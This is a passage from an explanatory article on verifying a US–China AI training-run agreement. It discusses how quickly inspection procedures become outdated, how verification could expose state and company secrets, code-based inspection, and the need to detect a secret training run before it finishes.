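Procedures could go out of date quickly. The chemical inspectors' rules of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. An inspectorate that took four years to prepare, as the OPCW did, could see two to eight such changes before its first visit. The method for choosing a random sample won't change, and reading serial numbers probably won't change much, but the signs that distinguish training from other work might become unreliable within a year. The treaty should leave those details to a manual that technical staff can revise, and the inspectorate should repeat its mock inspections whenever a new type of chip becomes common.

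### More assurance and more exposure

Mark Daley, a computer scientist at Western University in Canada, thinks a deeper problem is that inspectors cannot easily tell whether a state is complying without also learning its secrets. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he considers an agreement under which the United States and China would tell each other about large training runs. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how the operator connects them and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how fast the country could build a military model, or how a leading company trains its systems.

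Daley describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying restricts access, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better technology may not help, because AI that can spot a banned training run can also find secrets in harmless-looking data. Even a series of yes-or-no answers might show when a company runs its experiments. A government also has to worry about what a rival with better AI could learn from the same records years later.

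Harack is more hopeful, because code can delete the data it inspects, whereas a human inspector can't forget it. Both sides can read the code beforehand and confirm that it reports only the result. This answers much of the worry about any single test, but not Daley's concern that a rival could combine many results with satellite images, job advertisements and export records.

Baker quotes an IAEA report saying that the agency had handled safeguards information since 1970 without a substantiated case of improper disclosure. This is the IAEA's own assessment, but it suggests that an international body can keep commercial secrets for decades. However, UNSCOM lost Iraq's cooperation partly over suspicions of spying, and American and Chinese officials would probably be at least as suspicious of each other.

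Daley proposes reducing the exposure and measuring what remains. Designers should state exactly what each device could reveal, then try to extract more from it, including by sending it the same query many times. The inspected state should be able to see what the inspectors collected and kept. He also wants companies, governments and independent scientists to test the devices together before negotiators become attached to their positions. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for the nuclear test ban, but took two decades. Daley recommends short rounds of testing, which each country could begin separately.

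Tests can't settle how much doubt a government should accept. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, neither figure came from a scientist. The treaty the two governments signed that year left out underground tests. Governments negotiating over data centres would have to make similar choices about the 95% in the sampling calculation and how many missing chips matter.

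They would also have to agree on how quickly inspectors must detect a violation. A missile found a month late is still one missile that its owner can destroy, but a company or government can copy a finished AI model in minutes. Inspectors who discover a secret training run a month after it ends may therefore be too late to contain the model. For this reason, Daley wants monitoring during training and a fast way to challenge a suspicious run. Annual visits to count chips could provide neither, though monitors could use them to identify which buildings to watch.
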